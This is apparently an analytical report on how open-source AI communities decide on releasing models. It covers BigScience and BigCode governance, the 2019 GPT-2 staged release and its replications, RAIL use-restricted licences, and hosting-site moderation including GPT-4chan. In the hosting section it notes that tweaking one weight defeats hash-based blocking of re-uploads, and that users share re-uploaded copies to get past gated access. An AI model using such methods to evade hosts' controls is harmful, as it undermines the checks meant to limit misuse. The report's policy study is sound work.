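EleutherAI has therefore moved some of the decision to an earlier stage. It still publishes the weights, but a group that controls the training data can now choose beforehand what knowledge to leave out of the model, without asking forty people to keep a secret. That choice at least partly survives the release. Leahy has left EleutherAI, which went on publishing without him, and campaigns for strict limits on the most powerful AI.

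### Why training concentrates authority

In most of these projects, many people contributed but a few made the final decisions. This is partly because of how people train models, and the habits or personalities of those few may also have contributed.

A large training run is expensive to repeat. Hughes and colleagues report that the base version of StarCoder took 320,256 processor-hours. That is about 26 days on 512 processors. If each processor costs two dollars an hour to rent, a dissenting group would need roughly $640,000 to train its own version, even if it started with BigCode's data and software. Supporters of a losing proposal in Debian can build it in their spare time to show that it works, but in a model project they can usually run only small tests, not train the full-sized alternative.

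A project that builds a model can't easily let two factions work separately and combine the results later. Programmers who change different parts of a program can usually merge their work, using a tool that flags conflicting lines. A model's weights don't divide into separate parts like this, because training adjusts all of them together.

A tiny network with two middle units can score software by subtracting failed tests from passed tests. In one version, the first unit carries the number of passed tests and the second the number of failed ones, and the output multiplies them by 1 and −1. In another version, the units are swapped, so the output multiplies them by −1 and 1. Both versions give the same scores. But if their weights are averaged, each unit carries half the sum of the two numbers and the output multiplies both units by 0, so the merged network gives every program a score of zero.

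Two large models trained separately differ in this way across a huge number of units. There are methods for matching the units before averaging. Averaging often works for models fine-tuned from the same original, so communities do merge variants of a published model. But they can't count on merging two models that began from different starting points, so they have to settle disagreements about data and design before the main training run.

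The date of the training run can also affect who decides. Akiki and colleagues explain that BigScience had to have its data ready when the supercomputer became available. Ideally, it would have agreed on rules for handling data, then found the data, then prepared and analysed it, but the deadline forced the groups to do much of this at the same time. It is hard to predict how long a group will take to reach consensus, so when a deadline is close, somebody has to cut the discussion short. The person who talks to the computing centre is well placed to do this because they know exactly when the deadline is.

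Owning the computers doesn't by itself give a sponsor authority. BigCode came closer to giving its sponsors authority, because its written procedure left the final decision to the steering committee. BigScience is harder to judge, because its stated method was consensus but one company's officer could overrule everybody.

For keeping a model private, though, control of the computers may matter more than whether anyone accepts the decision. Suppose a sponsor trains a model on a cluster that ten of its employees can log in to. A thousand volunteers may have helped with the data, but only those ten can leak the weights, and they could lose their jobs for doing so. By excluding the volunteers, the sponsor can keep the model private much more easily than the six regulars on the chat server could if each had a copy.

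### Committees, public money and commons

Many of the people who built these projects don't see central control as a failing. The interviewee from EleutherAI said that BigScience "was done by committee" and that this was a poor way to run a research project. The interviewee thought that committees take a lot of work and end in compromise, when dozens of people need a clear direction. This is one person's impression, and BigScience did finish its model, BLOOM. But BigCode's organisers drew a similar lesson, and SpeakLeash's founders kept the training to themselves for much the same reason.

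The complaint is strongest for technical choices, where a mediocre compromise can waste a month of computing time. It is weaker for the decision to release a model, which needs no special engineering skill, can wait a week, and cannot be reversed. A project could give a small team full control of training and still require wider agreement before it publishes the model. None of the grassroots projects discussed here is known to have had such a rule.

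Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that governments should do more of the work. They say that published weights are of little use to people who can't afford to run them, and that a company can stop releasing models whenever it likes. They propose public funding for running and improving models as well as training them, and control by publicly accountable bodies such as universities, national laboratories and non-profits.

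One objection is that public technology projects are often slow and badly managed, and that companies may capture them. Tan and colleagues accept the risk but point to successes such as GPS and the physics laboratory CERN. They think having no serious alternative to private control would be worse.

In BigScience, a useful test of this proposal, the public paid for the supercomputer, but a private company had the final say over the model. Public funding gives the public a say in whether a model is released only if the terms of the grant provide for it, for example by requiring an independent panel to approve publication. A public laboratory that trained the model itself could withhold it, but it would do so as an employer, just as a company does. That might well be better than leaving the decision to a company, but it wouldn't be a community deciding without a boss.

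Commons governance, which Garrido-Merchán recommends, would leave more of the decision to the members if they owned the cluster together. They would need a lot of money to do so, and the members who paid most would probably expect more votes. A neutral foundation can also look after a project, as the Linux Foundation's AI group does for the RWKV model family. Another experiment, Marin, does its research in public from the first day, and outsiders can propose and review changes. This lets them object before training and leaves the project with less to withhold afterwards.

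### Companies make the strongest open models

Companies now train and release the strongest open models, and communities mostly adapt them. Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that well-funded companies had trained all of the strongest and most-used open models. In May 2025, people were downloading one of Meta's smaller Llama models about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for a model from Ai2. Downloads are a poor measure of quality, but the gap in use is very large.

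The pattern continued in 2026, when companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek led the field of Chinese models that American developers were reworking.

These companies don't have to consult the people who will adapt a powerful model before releasing it. Those people can ask for the weights and can refuse to work on a model they consider dangerous, but they have no vote on whether the company publishes it. After it is published, they can withhold only their own versions.

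## Has a community ever held back a model that its members could release?

In 2019 many AI researchers held back copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 for several months, although nobody could have stopped them from publishing. OpenAI had announced the model that February and declined to release it in full. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and several people who built similar models, some of whom had also explained their choices in public at the time. These accounts make this the best-documented case of researchers deciding whether to follow a restriction that didn't bind them.

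### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue an invented news story for several paragraphs, more coherently than any earlier model. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper and the smallest version, but withheld the training code, the data and the three larger versions. In May it began calling this a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch how people used each one.

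A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that he realised how good the model had become while sitting in an airport, using it to generate false stories about Brexit. But he also said that withholding it was partly symbolic. He expected much more powerful models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding things back before it mattered. He had also noticed that Google was working on similar models and wanted OpenAI to shape the discussion first.

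As a company, OpenAI could decide what to do with its own file, but the plan also depended on outsiders, who could read the paper and build the model themselves. Shevlane gives several reasons why they were unlikely to cooperate. Researchers from nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at one leading machine-learning conference in 2020. More than half of such papers usually come from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Researchers also need publications to advance their careers.

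| 2019 | Who | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | 124 million parameters | Three larger versions |
| May | OpenAI | 355 million | Two larger versions |
| May | Grover team | Smaller models and training code | Largest text generator |
| June | Connor Leahy | Medium-sized copy and code | Full-sized copy |
| August | OpenAI | 774 million | Largest version |
| August | Brown University students | Full-sized copy | |
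| September | Salesforce | 1.63 billion | |
| September | Grover team | Largest text generator | |
| November | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | |

### Complying without agreeing

Researchers at the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2 trained the Grover model on news articles. A user could supply a headline and a web address, and Grover would write a matching article. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

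Rowan Zellers, the team's lead author, disagreed with OpenAI's approach. He thought the best way to detect machine-written news was with a similar model, and that keeping these models from researchers was therefore more dangerous than releasing them. He still held back the largest version for about four months, because some colleagues considered such models dangerous and he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way".

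This restraint was far from complete. Zellers gave the largest model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. The team also published everything needed to train a full-sized version. It released a full-sized detector too, and Shevlane suspects an attacker might have recovered the text generator from it.

Several companies also went along with OpenAI. Hugging Face, which was then making a chatbot, trained its own copy and said it wouldn't publish a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that going first would have been unfair, and that it expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but followed OpenAI out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Nvidia published the code for a larger model but not the weights.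 The senior OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity.

### The student who changed his mind

On 6 June Leahy (2019), who would later co-found EleutherAI, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2. He was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich and had never worked with this type of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours and cost him 600 to 800 euros. He said he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

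Leahy told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information. He said OpenAI's warnings had also made GPT-2 seem mysterious and a little scary, which made copying it much cooler. A group that announces it is withholding something dangerous may therefore attract people who enjoy a challenge.

Leahy emailed OpenAI as he posted the announcement, and by the next day he was talking to Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of GPT-2's developers. Clark told him more about how people might misuse the model, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about the risks but still inclined to publish.

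Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then tried a different argument. He told Leahy that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that he was concerned about more powerful future systems, whose developers would need time to check that they were safe. If researchers treated delay as normal, those developers would be under less pressure to rush. Leahy was immediately convinced. He didn't want to become the famous case of someone who broke the norm, and on 13 June he announced that he wouldn't release the model.

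Shlegeris's argument worked without requiring him and Leahy to agree that GPT-2 was dangerous. Leahy kept most of his opinions but deferred to OpenAI in his actions, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. But the argument would also apply if a developer exaggerated a risk to keep a valuable model to itself. A community that adopted a norm of deferring to developers would need a way to question their claims, or at least a limit on how long everyone else had to wait.

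Leahy's copy was also far weaker than he had believed. His *Addendum*, published on the same day as his decision, compares the copy with GPT-2 on three tests. In one, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and the copy 109.47. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. A score of 8.63 is roughly like choosing among nine equally likely words, and 109.47 is like choosing among 109.

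He had made several mistakes when he first evaluated the model, including letting test material into the training data. He now thought it was less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. However, he believed the faults would be easy to fix and that starting from his copy could save somebody a lot of computing power, so withholding it may still have had some effect.

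### How the restraint ended

On 20 August OpenAI released the second-largest version of GPT-2 and described coordination between research groups as "difficult, but possible". OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-sized copy. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published one. Their model scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 on most tests but better than the version OpenAI had just released.

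Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two students with no experience of language modelling could replicate GPT-2, very many other people could too. They also shared Zellers's view that defenders needed these models to detect machine-written text. They had built their copy by adapting the code that the Grover team published in May. Zellers had held back his largest model, but publishing the code made it easier for other people to release one.

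According to Gokaslan and colleagues, training such a model from scratch would cost about $50,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had used about $500,000 worth of free computing power on ten attempts, and that the first was the best. He thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

The students had written to GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions but got no reply, and they didn't contact OpenAI's policy staff. Nobody tried to persuade them as Clark and Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy. They had thought about their reasons and might have gone ahead anyway, but Leahy had also had reasons before a phone call changed his mind.

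*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says that OpenAI was largely unable to learn how other groups' replications were going. It often didn't know whom to ask, and it relied on the people it did reach to speak candidly about private research. Leahy made this easier by publicly announcing his plans more than three weeks before his deadline.

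The students also published their training data, which outlasted their model. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that people downloaded it about 1.2 million times in February 2023, when it was the most popular dataset on Hugging Face. Gokaslan thought it had become a standard because OpenAI never released its own dataset.

In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Users could choose the style of its text, such as that of a post on Reddit's conspiracy forum. Many researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to propagandists, and CTRL weakened that argument.

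*CTRL* (2019) describes how Salesforce's researchers imagined possible misuses before publishing and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other groups, to review the release plan. The researchers rejected a voluntary moratorium, arguing that these had failed to control other technologies. They released the model with a request not to use it to promote things like violence, hate or environmental destruction, but admitted that the request had "no legal force". They also asked users to email them about how they were using the model, though people planning to cause harm had no reason to do so.

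The Grover team then released its largest model too, because similar ones were already public. OpenAI released its largest GPT-2 model in November, nine months after first announcing GPT-2. It had found little evidence of misuse, but the senior employee admitted that the spread of similar models had also influenced the decision. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI could no longer rely on secrecy once motivated people could replicate its results.

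### Google could have refused

The Grover team, Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud computers. Leahy and the students got free computing power through a programme for researchers. The Grover team thanked Google for credits, and Salesforce thanked it for technical help.

Leahy had almost given up because the machines he had been using didn't have enough memory. When Google's staff asked for feedback, he told them he was trying to make GPT-2 and needed something bigger, and they gave it to him. He estimated that the computing power for the project was worth about $43,000.

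Gokaslan said Google had commercial reasons for this generosity. Its own processors competed with Nvidia's, and for a while models like GPT-2 were much easier to train on Google's. Each new project helped to advertise this. But Leahy had attracted a lot of attention, and Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Gokaslan said the staff didn't want reporters to write about Google giving away "lots of dangerous compute".

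These requests suggest that the staff knew the releases were controversial. They could have declined to help, or made the computing power conditional on following OpenAI's timetable. Either step would probably have delayed the copies without preventing them. Gokaslan thought he and Cohen could have found computers elsewhere, perhaps through a friend whose start-up had spare credits. But the restriction lasted only months, so even a short delay would have made a noticeable difference.

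Google's own researchers later trained a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and announced it in January 2020. They did not release the weights, partly because of safety concerns, although Google had earlier helped outsiders publish similar models.

### A norm that nearly held, or an empty gesture?

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it delayed public access to a model comparable to the largest GPT-2 by about four to seven months. Several groups that could have published chose not to, even though some of them thought OpenAI was wrong about the danger. On this reading, a norm of caution was beginning to form and might have lasted longer if OpenAI had found the Brown students and Salesforce in time.

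The effects also continued after 2019. In early 2020, Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model but didn't share the weights. The senior OpenAI employee attributed this to worries about machine-written text. He thought OpenAI had changed how the press covered such releases, so companies could no longer assume that a new model would get favourable coverage.

A more sceptical reading is that these groups lost very little by cooperating. Leahy held back a model that didn't work well, Hugging Face expected to wait only a short time, and Nvidia avoided bad publicity. OpenAI's staff described their decision as partly symbolic. GPT-2 also seems to have done little harm after its release, so we can't learn much from this case about what people would do with a model that was both dangerous and valuable.

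Some critics thought withholding GPT-2 was harmful in itself. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, argued that keeping it private was unnecessary for safety and would hold back research. The digital-rights group EFF feared that other companies would copy OpenAI and publish less, making AI research look more like an arms race between corporate giants.

The norm may have achieved more than the sceptics think, though they are probably right that it was easy to follow. Zellers would have been happy to publish his working model but held it back out of consideration for people he disagreed with. Leahy's decision was also somewhat hard on him, because he had promised the public a model and then had to explain why he was keeping it. These cases show that people will sometimes limit what they publish without being ordered or threatened.

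But this kind of cooperation was too weak, because a single team could defeat it by releasing a model. By Shevlane's account, at least five teams outside OpenAI kept a large language model private in 2019: Hugging Face, AI21, Nvidia, Leahy, and a group from Facebook and Harvard. Three others published one before OpenAI did. Even if each of these eight teams had independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did so would have been 43 per cent.

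Most of the teams that held back also worked for companies. Shevlane argues that companies can hold back research more easily because they review it before publication and can block it. A doctoral student he interviewed said that a firm paying someone $200,000 a year can tell them to follow a norm, whereas nobody can tell universities around the world to do so. The apparent cooperation across a community was therefore partly a series of decisions by managers. Salesforce's managers had the same power but didn't use it to withhold CTRL.

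Leahy didn't remain committed to withholding models, and by 2021 he was defending their release on behalf of EleutherAI. In a post on the subject, EleutherAI argued that trying to keep such models from bad actors was futile, and that the most dangerous 1 per cent of those actors would probably cause more than 99 per cent of the damage.

### Two later cases

OpenAI let four outside research groups study the larger versions of GPT-2, under negotiated legal agreements or through a secure way to query the model. This limited how many people had the file. Solaiman and colleagues noted that each additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely. The first full-sized model that the public could download was a replica, so the restriction on OpenAI's own file seems to have worked.

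In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language models with approved researchers, on condition that they used them only for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people quickly copied them. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but it couldn't recover those already downloaded. One person with access was enough to end the restriction, so nobody had to train a replacement the way the Brown students did for GPT-2.

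Stability AI, which sponsored the image generator Stable Diffusion, first let people use the model on the company's computers in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

That October, the model's own developers disagreed over the release of version 1.5. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, was delaying it, saying it wanted to do more to prevent illegal uses. Runway, a company whose researchers had helped create Stable Diffusion, published the weights on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to take them down, but Runway replied that it had every right to publish a model it had helped develop. Stability AI soon withdrew its request.

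Stability AI was in a stronger position than OpenAI had been with the Brown students, because it had paid for the training and was working with the people who wanted to publish. But Runway had the file and didn't accept that a sponsor was entitled to decide for everyone. The two companies needed to agree before the training began on who could approve a release.

### How long could restraint last now?

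Students are no longer likely to copy the best models with free computing power. The cost of training had already begun to limit how many groups could copy them by the time of GPT-3, which took about ten or more times as much computing power as GPT-2. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, came out in July 2022. Higher costs probably contributed more to that two-year gap than any norm did.

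The gap has since become much shorter because many companies can afford to train large models, and some publish the weights. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the average lag suggests that if the leading developers all kept a new capability private, the public would have something similar about four months later. That is at the lower end of Shevlane's estimate for GPT-2.

For some purposes the delay might be even shorter. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) says that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rivals its American competitors. It also reports that the Czech company Aisle reproduced the software vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Mythos using a smaller, cheaper model, with more sophisticated software coordinating the work. Reproducing a discovery is usually easier than making it, so this doesn't show that the models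 were equally good. But attackers can also improve the software around an open model without waiting for a more capable one to be released.

A leading developer might gain more time by keeping a model completely secret, because if it sells access, competitors can study what the model does and train their own models on its answers. But secrecy would mean giving up the income from selling access, and other companies might still discover the same methods independently.

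The delay would be much longer only if the companies that publish open models also held back. Suppose three of them are four, five and seven months behind the leading developers. Persuading the first to withhold its model would add one month to the delay, and also persuading the second would add two more. Unlike Leahy, these companies would be giving up models that work, and many publish weights to attract customers.

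## Can a licence bind people who took no part in the decision?

A community that publishes a model's weights can still try to use the law to control what people do with them. A use-restricted licence is meant to turn a request like the one Salesforce made to CTRL's users into a legal duty, even for people who have never heard of the community that wrote the licence.

### Permission with conditions

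A copyright owner can stop others from copying a work, and a licence is the owner's permission to copy it. Ordinary open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 attach light conditions, like keeping the copyright notices. A use-restricted licence also lists purposes for which nobody may use the work.

The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. BigScience (2022) published one called Open RAIL-M, which any developer can attach to a model. Users get free and irrevocable permission to copy, change and distribute the model, but not to use it in thirteen listed ways, which include harassing people, impersonating them without consent, giving medical advice and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime.

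Suppose a start-up fine-tunes the model to answer customers' questions and sells the result to an airline. The start-up can add its own terms, but its contract with the airline must include the same thirteen prohibitions. If the airline gives a modified version to a contractor, it must pass on the prohibitions too. A company that only offers access to the model over the internet has the same duty, and so does one that trains a new model to imitate the original's answers.

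Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) pass on restrictions to later users through a method taken from copyleft licences such as the GPL. Copyleft licences pass on users' freedoms by requiring anyone who distributes a modified program to offer it on the same terms.

### From BLOOM to StarCoder

BigScience's members first considered banning commercial use of BLOOM. According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), they found commercial use hard to define and often less relevant to the risk of harm than other features of a use. For instance, someone can run a harassment campaign without making money from it, and a company might sell a harmless translation service. The members instead decided to restrict particular uses, drawing on the model card's list of unsuitable uses, participants' opinions and the European Union's planned AI Act.

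Within BigScience, the working groups on law and ethics and on model governance made the decisions about the licence, according to the *FAQ* of the RAIL Initiative, which has promoted such licences since 2019. In BLOOM's licence, dated May 2022, BigScience (2022) wrote that the community did not aim to impose its values on users, but wanted to protect itself from inappropriate uses of its work. It is hard for a community to protect itself in this way without imposing some of its values on users.

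In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a project member posting as yjernite invited comments. A researcher who worked on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text objected that the rule against passing off machine-written text as human would affect the entire field.

Many people also asked whether they were allowed to redistribute BLOOM. They were, and the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* gives this confusion as one reason for putting "Open" in the name of the general version of the licence that August.

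Other developers then changed the list for Stable Diffusion, leaving out the rule on machine-generated content and the ban on impersonation, which had named deepfakes as an example. People are much more likely to make deepfakes with an image generator than with BLOOM, so dropping the impersonation ban removed one of the restrictions that mattered most, although the ban on harassment remained. BigScience couldn't object, because Stable Diffusion wasn't derived from its model.

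BigCode also wrote its own version, which it used for StarCoder. The RAIL Initiative reported that BigCode planned to add restrictions specific to models that write code, and expected to drop a clause requiring users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. BigScience had meant that clause for serious failures, but users feared they would have to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse. BigCode described the finished licence as suitable for any machine-learning model.

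### Why open-source advocates object

The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's standard for software licences, forbids restricting the fields in which people may use a program. RAILs break this rule, and the RAIL Initiative agrees that they aren't open-source licences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore lists BLOOM separately from fully open models, although its weights, code and data are all available. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), the spread of such licences is partly why the Open Source Initiative began work on a definition for AI.

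One argument for the rule is that somebody has to decide which uses are acceptable, and a list written in advance will block some good ones. BigScience's ban on medical advice applies even to a hospital that has carefully tested its own fine-tuned version of the model. BigScience also bans breaking any applicable law, which could affect a journalist in a country where criticising the government is a crime. The RAIL Initiative answers that users who have fixed a problem can ask the licensor for separate permission, but this is practical only if the licensor is easy to find.

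In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) defend the licences as part of a larger set of tools. They point out that ethical charters for AI rarely explain how to achieve their goals. They add that companies can punish employees who break a charter, but that responsibility is harder to assign outside companies. A licence puts a community's values into terms that a court might enforce.

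This is a fair defence, but many of the least controversial restrictions, such as the one on exploiting children, mostly repeat the criminal law. A licence adds most where the law allows a use that the community wants to stop, and users are also most likely to disagree with the community in those cases.

### What it takes to enforce a licence

Developers may not have a copyright in weights that they could license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that no precedent settles the question, but that protection is unlikely because copyright requires a human author. People write source code, whereas an automatic procedure sets the values of the weights. A developer could reply that people made creative choices about the data and the design, but a court might not accept that these choices make the weights a work of authorship.

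A RAIL's ability to bind outsiders depends heavily on copyright. Without copyright, a developer can fall back on contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ana accepts a RAIL, downloads the model and reposts it without the licence. Ben downloads her copy and uses it to harass someone. If copyright protects the weights, the owner can sue Ben for copying them without valid permission, even though the two have never dealt with each other. If it doesn't, Ana has still breached her contract, but Ben isn't bound by it because he never agreed to it.

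American courts have enforced open licences for ordinary software on this basis. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that a company could infringe copyright by ignoring the licence conditions on freely shared model-railway software, though nobody disputed that a person had written that software.

Somebody must also be entitled to sue and able to afford it. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the licence, describes a hypothetical case in which another company improves BigScience's model and someone uses the new version for harassment. It is unclear whether the victim or BigScience could sue, or only the second company. The post compares this with the Software Freedom Conservancy's lawsuit against Vizio. The Conservancy had bought Vizio televisions and argued that, as a buyer, it could enforce the GPL without being the software's author.

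BLOOM's case is even less clear because its licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a group that never became a legal entity. Jernite and colleagues described the collaboration as winding down in June 2022, before it had released the model. A participant with a valid copyright might sue alone, but free riding is likely, because one person would bear the cost of a case that benefited everyone. A company or foundation that owned the rights and had a legal budget could sue much more easily.

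The licensor also has to find out about the breach. If someone reposts a model without the list of restrictions, anyone can see that the list is missing. The RAIL Initiative suggests contacting that person first and then, if necessary, the site hosting the model. But if someone uses the model for harassment on a private computer, the licensor may see only the messages and be unable to tell which model generated them. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it has no connection to a copy on someone else's computer.

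The RAIL Initiative gives only hypothetical examples of enforcement and treats going to court as a last resort. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) judges that the licence terms of open-weight models are often hard to enforce, and mentions Meta's experience. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but couldn't take the model back.

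These licences may still deter some people, though an anonymous harasser has much less to fear than a large company. A large company has a reputation to lose and lawyers who read licences, so it may avoid a forbidden use even if a lawsuit is unlikely.

### Making people agree first

Developers can strengthen the contract by requiring people to accept the terms before downloading a model. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an American court refused to hold users to terms they could have seen only by scrolling past the download button. A gated download avoids this problem by releasing the files only after users identify themselves, accept terms or get approval.

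Apertus is a Swiss project led by two universities and a national supercomputing centre. Its models use the open licence Apache 2.0, which forbids no particular uses, as Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*. But people who download the models from the project's Hugging Face pages must first agree to an acceptable-use policy, and the site records their agreement. This requirement also gives the project a way to send updates to the people running its models.

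Xu and colleagues do not claim that these arrangements are legally sufficient. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to repost the files without a gate, and people who download the new copy haven't agreed to the policy. Even someone who agreed could argue that the licence had already permitted the use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes permissive licences and use policies as fundamentally incompatible. Apertus's gate is therefore better at recording who agreed than at binding the people who receive the model from them.

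A developer can go further and approve each user individually. This gives the developer more control over who gets the first copies, but shuts out people who would do no harm. A hobbyist, or a student without a university email address, may find it hard to prove good intentions. BigScience wanted people to be able to study BLOOM wherever they lived or worked, and individual approval would have made that harder. The approach also fails if one approved user leaks the file, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

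### "There is no takesies-backsies"

Even if the law allowed it, contributors might not think they should restrict how people use their work. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's likeness replaces another's. They observed the project's discussions and interviewed eleven men from it, including developers, moderators and users. A 2019 study had found that 96 per cent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The project's leaders publicly opposed this use, and the researchers chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics.

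The leaders thought they had very little control over what people did with the software. They had released it under the GPL, which lets people run a program for any purpose, a right the free-software movement calls "Freedom 0". One contributor said of the licence, "There is no takesies-backsies". He was largely right, because changing it would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But a leader who complained about the lack of control had helped to choose the licence. Widder and colleagues found that members treated Freedom 0 more as an unquestioned norm than as the result of a decision.

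Many interviewees also thought that deepfake technology would spread whatever they did, because other programs already existed. Some regarded the software as a neutral tool, and one compared blaming its developers to blaming a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture. These beliefs made restrictions seem pointless. The leaders had discussed a filter to block pornography, but they expected someone to fork the project, remove the filter and draw users to a community without ethical rules.

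One participant disagreed, and thought built-in restrictions would stop many people, because most of those who wanted pornography weren't interested in how the software worked. This is a good reply to the argument that a removable filter is useless, since a restriction can reduce harm without stopping everyone. The reply is much weaker for a capability that one skilled person could use to do great damage.

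The leaders did control their own time and chat server. They refused to help people make pornographic deepfakes and banned those who asked. One leader sometimes learned of such uses from automatic crash reports, but tried to ignore what he learned because the reports helped him improve the program.

These were self-reports from one unusual project, and the interviews took place before BigScience published its licence, so they can't show what contributors to AI models think now. Some of the interviewees' reassurances are also out of date. They argued that making convincing deepfakes took more skill or more expensive hardware than most people had, but *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, examines the rise of accessible generators of non-consensual images.

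### The return to permissive licences

Leading developers seem to be moving away from use restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that 61.4 per cent of the top 500 models had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter article from June 2026, describes permissive licensing as the default among major open-weight developers, with only Meta's Llama keeping custom terms. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, whereas earlier Gemma models came with a list of prohibited uses.

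By contrast, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) says that leading releases still rely on custom licences. But its sources for this are from 2024 and 2025, so it may describe the situation before the recent changes.

Developers have a commercial reason to drop the restrictions. The RAIL Initiative itself warns that switching from a permissive licence to a RAIL might deter some users, and companies that publish weights usually want as many users as possible. Each permissive release also makes other developers' restrictions easier to avoid. If a community forbids medical advice, a company that wants to build a medical chatbot can avoid the community's terms by choosing a comparable model under Apache 2.0.

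## How much do hosting sites decide?

A developer who wants to enforce a licence may have to go to court, whereas a host can take a model down in minutes, whatever the licence says, because the files are on its own computers. Most open-source AI communities lack the power to command, but this control over the files gives hosts something close to it, at least over what appears on their sites.

### What a host can and can't do

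A host can delete a model's files, block downloads while leaving the model's page up, or require users to request access. Many model pages also have a box where visitors can try the model in a browser. The host can switch this off, which keeps out people who don't know how to run a model themselves. A milder measure is to label the model. Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag, for example, warns users about a model but doesn't stop them from downloading it.

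A host can also make a model hard to find by leaving it out of search results and recommendations. The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* describes the site's list of trending models as the place developers start when they want to know what is useful. Since a tiny fraction of the models gets most of the downloads, a place on that list may matter more to a developer than permission to upload. Developers can see when a host removes their model and complain, but if it drops down the list, they can't easily tell whether the host demoted it or people lost interest.

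A hosting site cannot delete copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It can try to block new uploads of the same file by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes. But changing one weight by a tiny amount gives the file a new hash without noticeably changing how the model behaves.

People get around access restrictions in a similar way. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, read the public discussions of Llama 3, which many people couldn't download because Meta had refused their requests. Some users told them where to find re-uploaded copies.

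### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an open model from EleutherAI on more than three million threads from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is full of racist posts. He then used the model to run bots that posted about 30,000 messages on the board without telling readers that they were automated. In June 2022 he published the weights on Hugging Face, along with a video about what he had done.

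Researchers complained on social media and on the model's discussion page. One of them, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, said that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Kilcher replied that such posts were already common on the message board and that nobody had shown any harm. Hugging Face at first left the model up, with warnings and without the box for trying it out. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, wrote that the company would probably have discouraged the bots if Kilcher had asked. Within days, Hugging Face blocked downloads.

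By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive. Hugging Face had no power over the bots, because Kilcher ran them himself.

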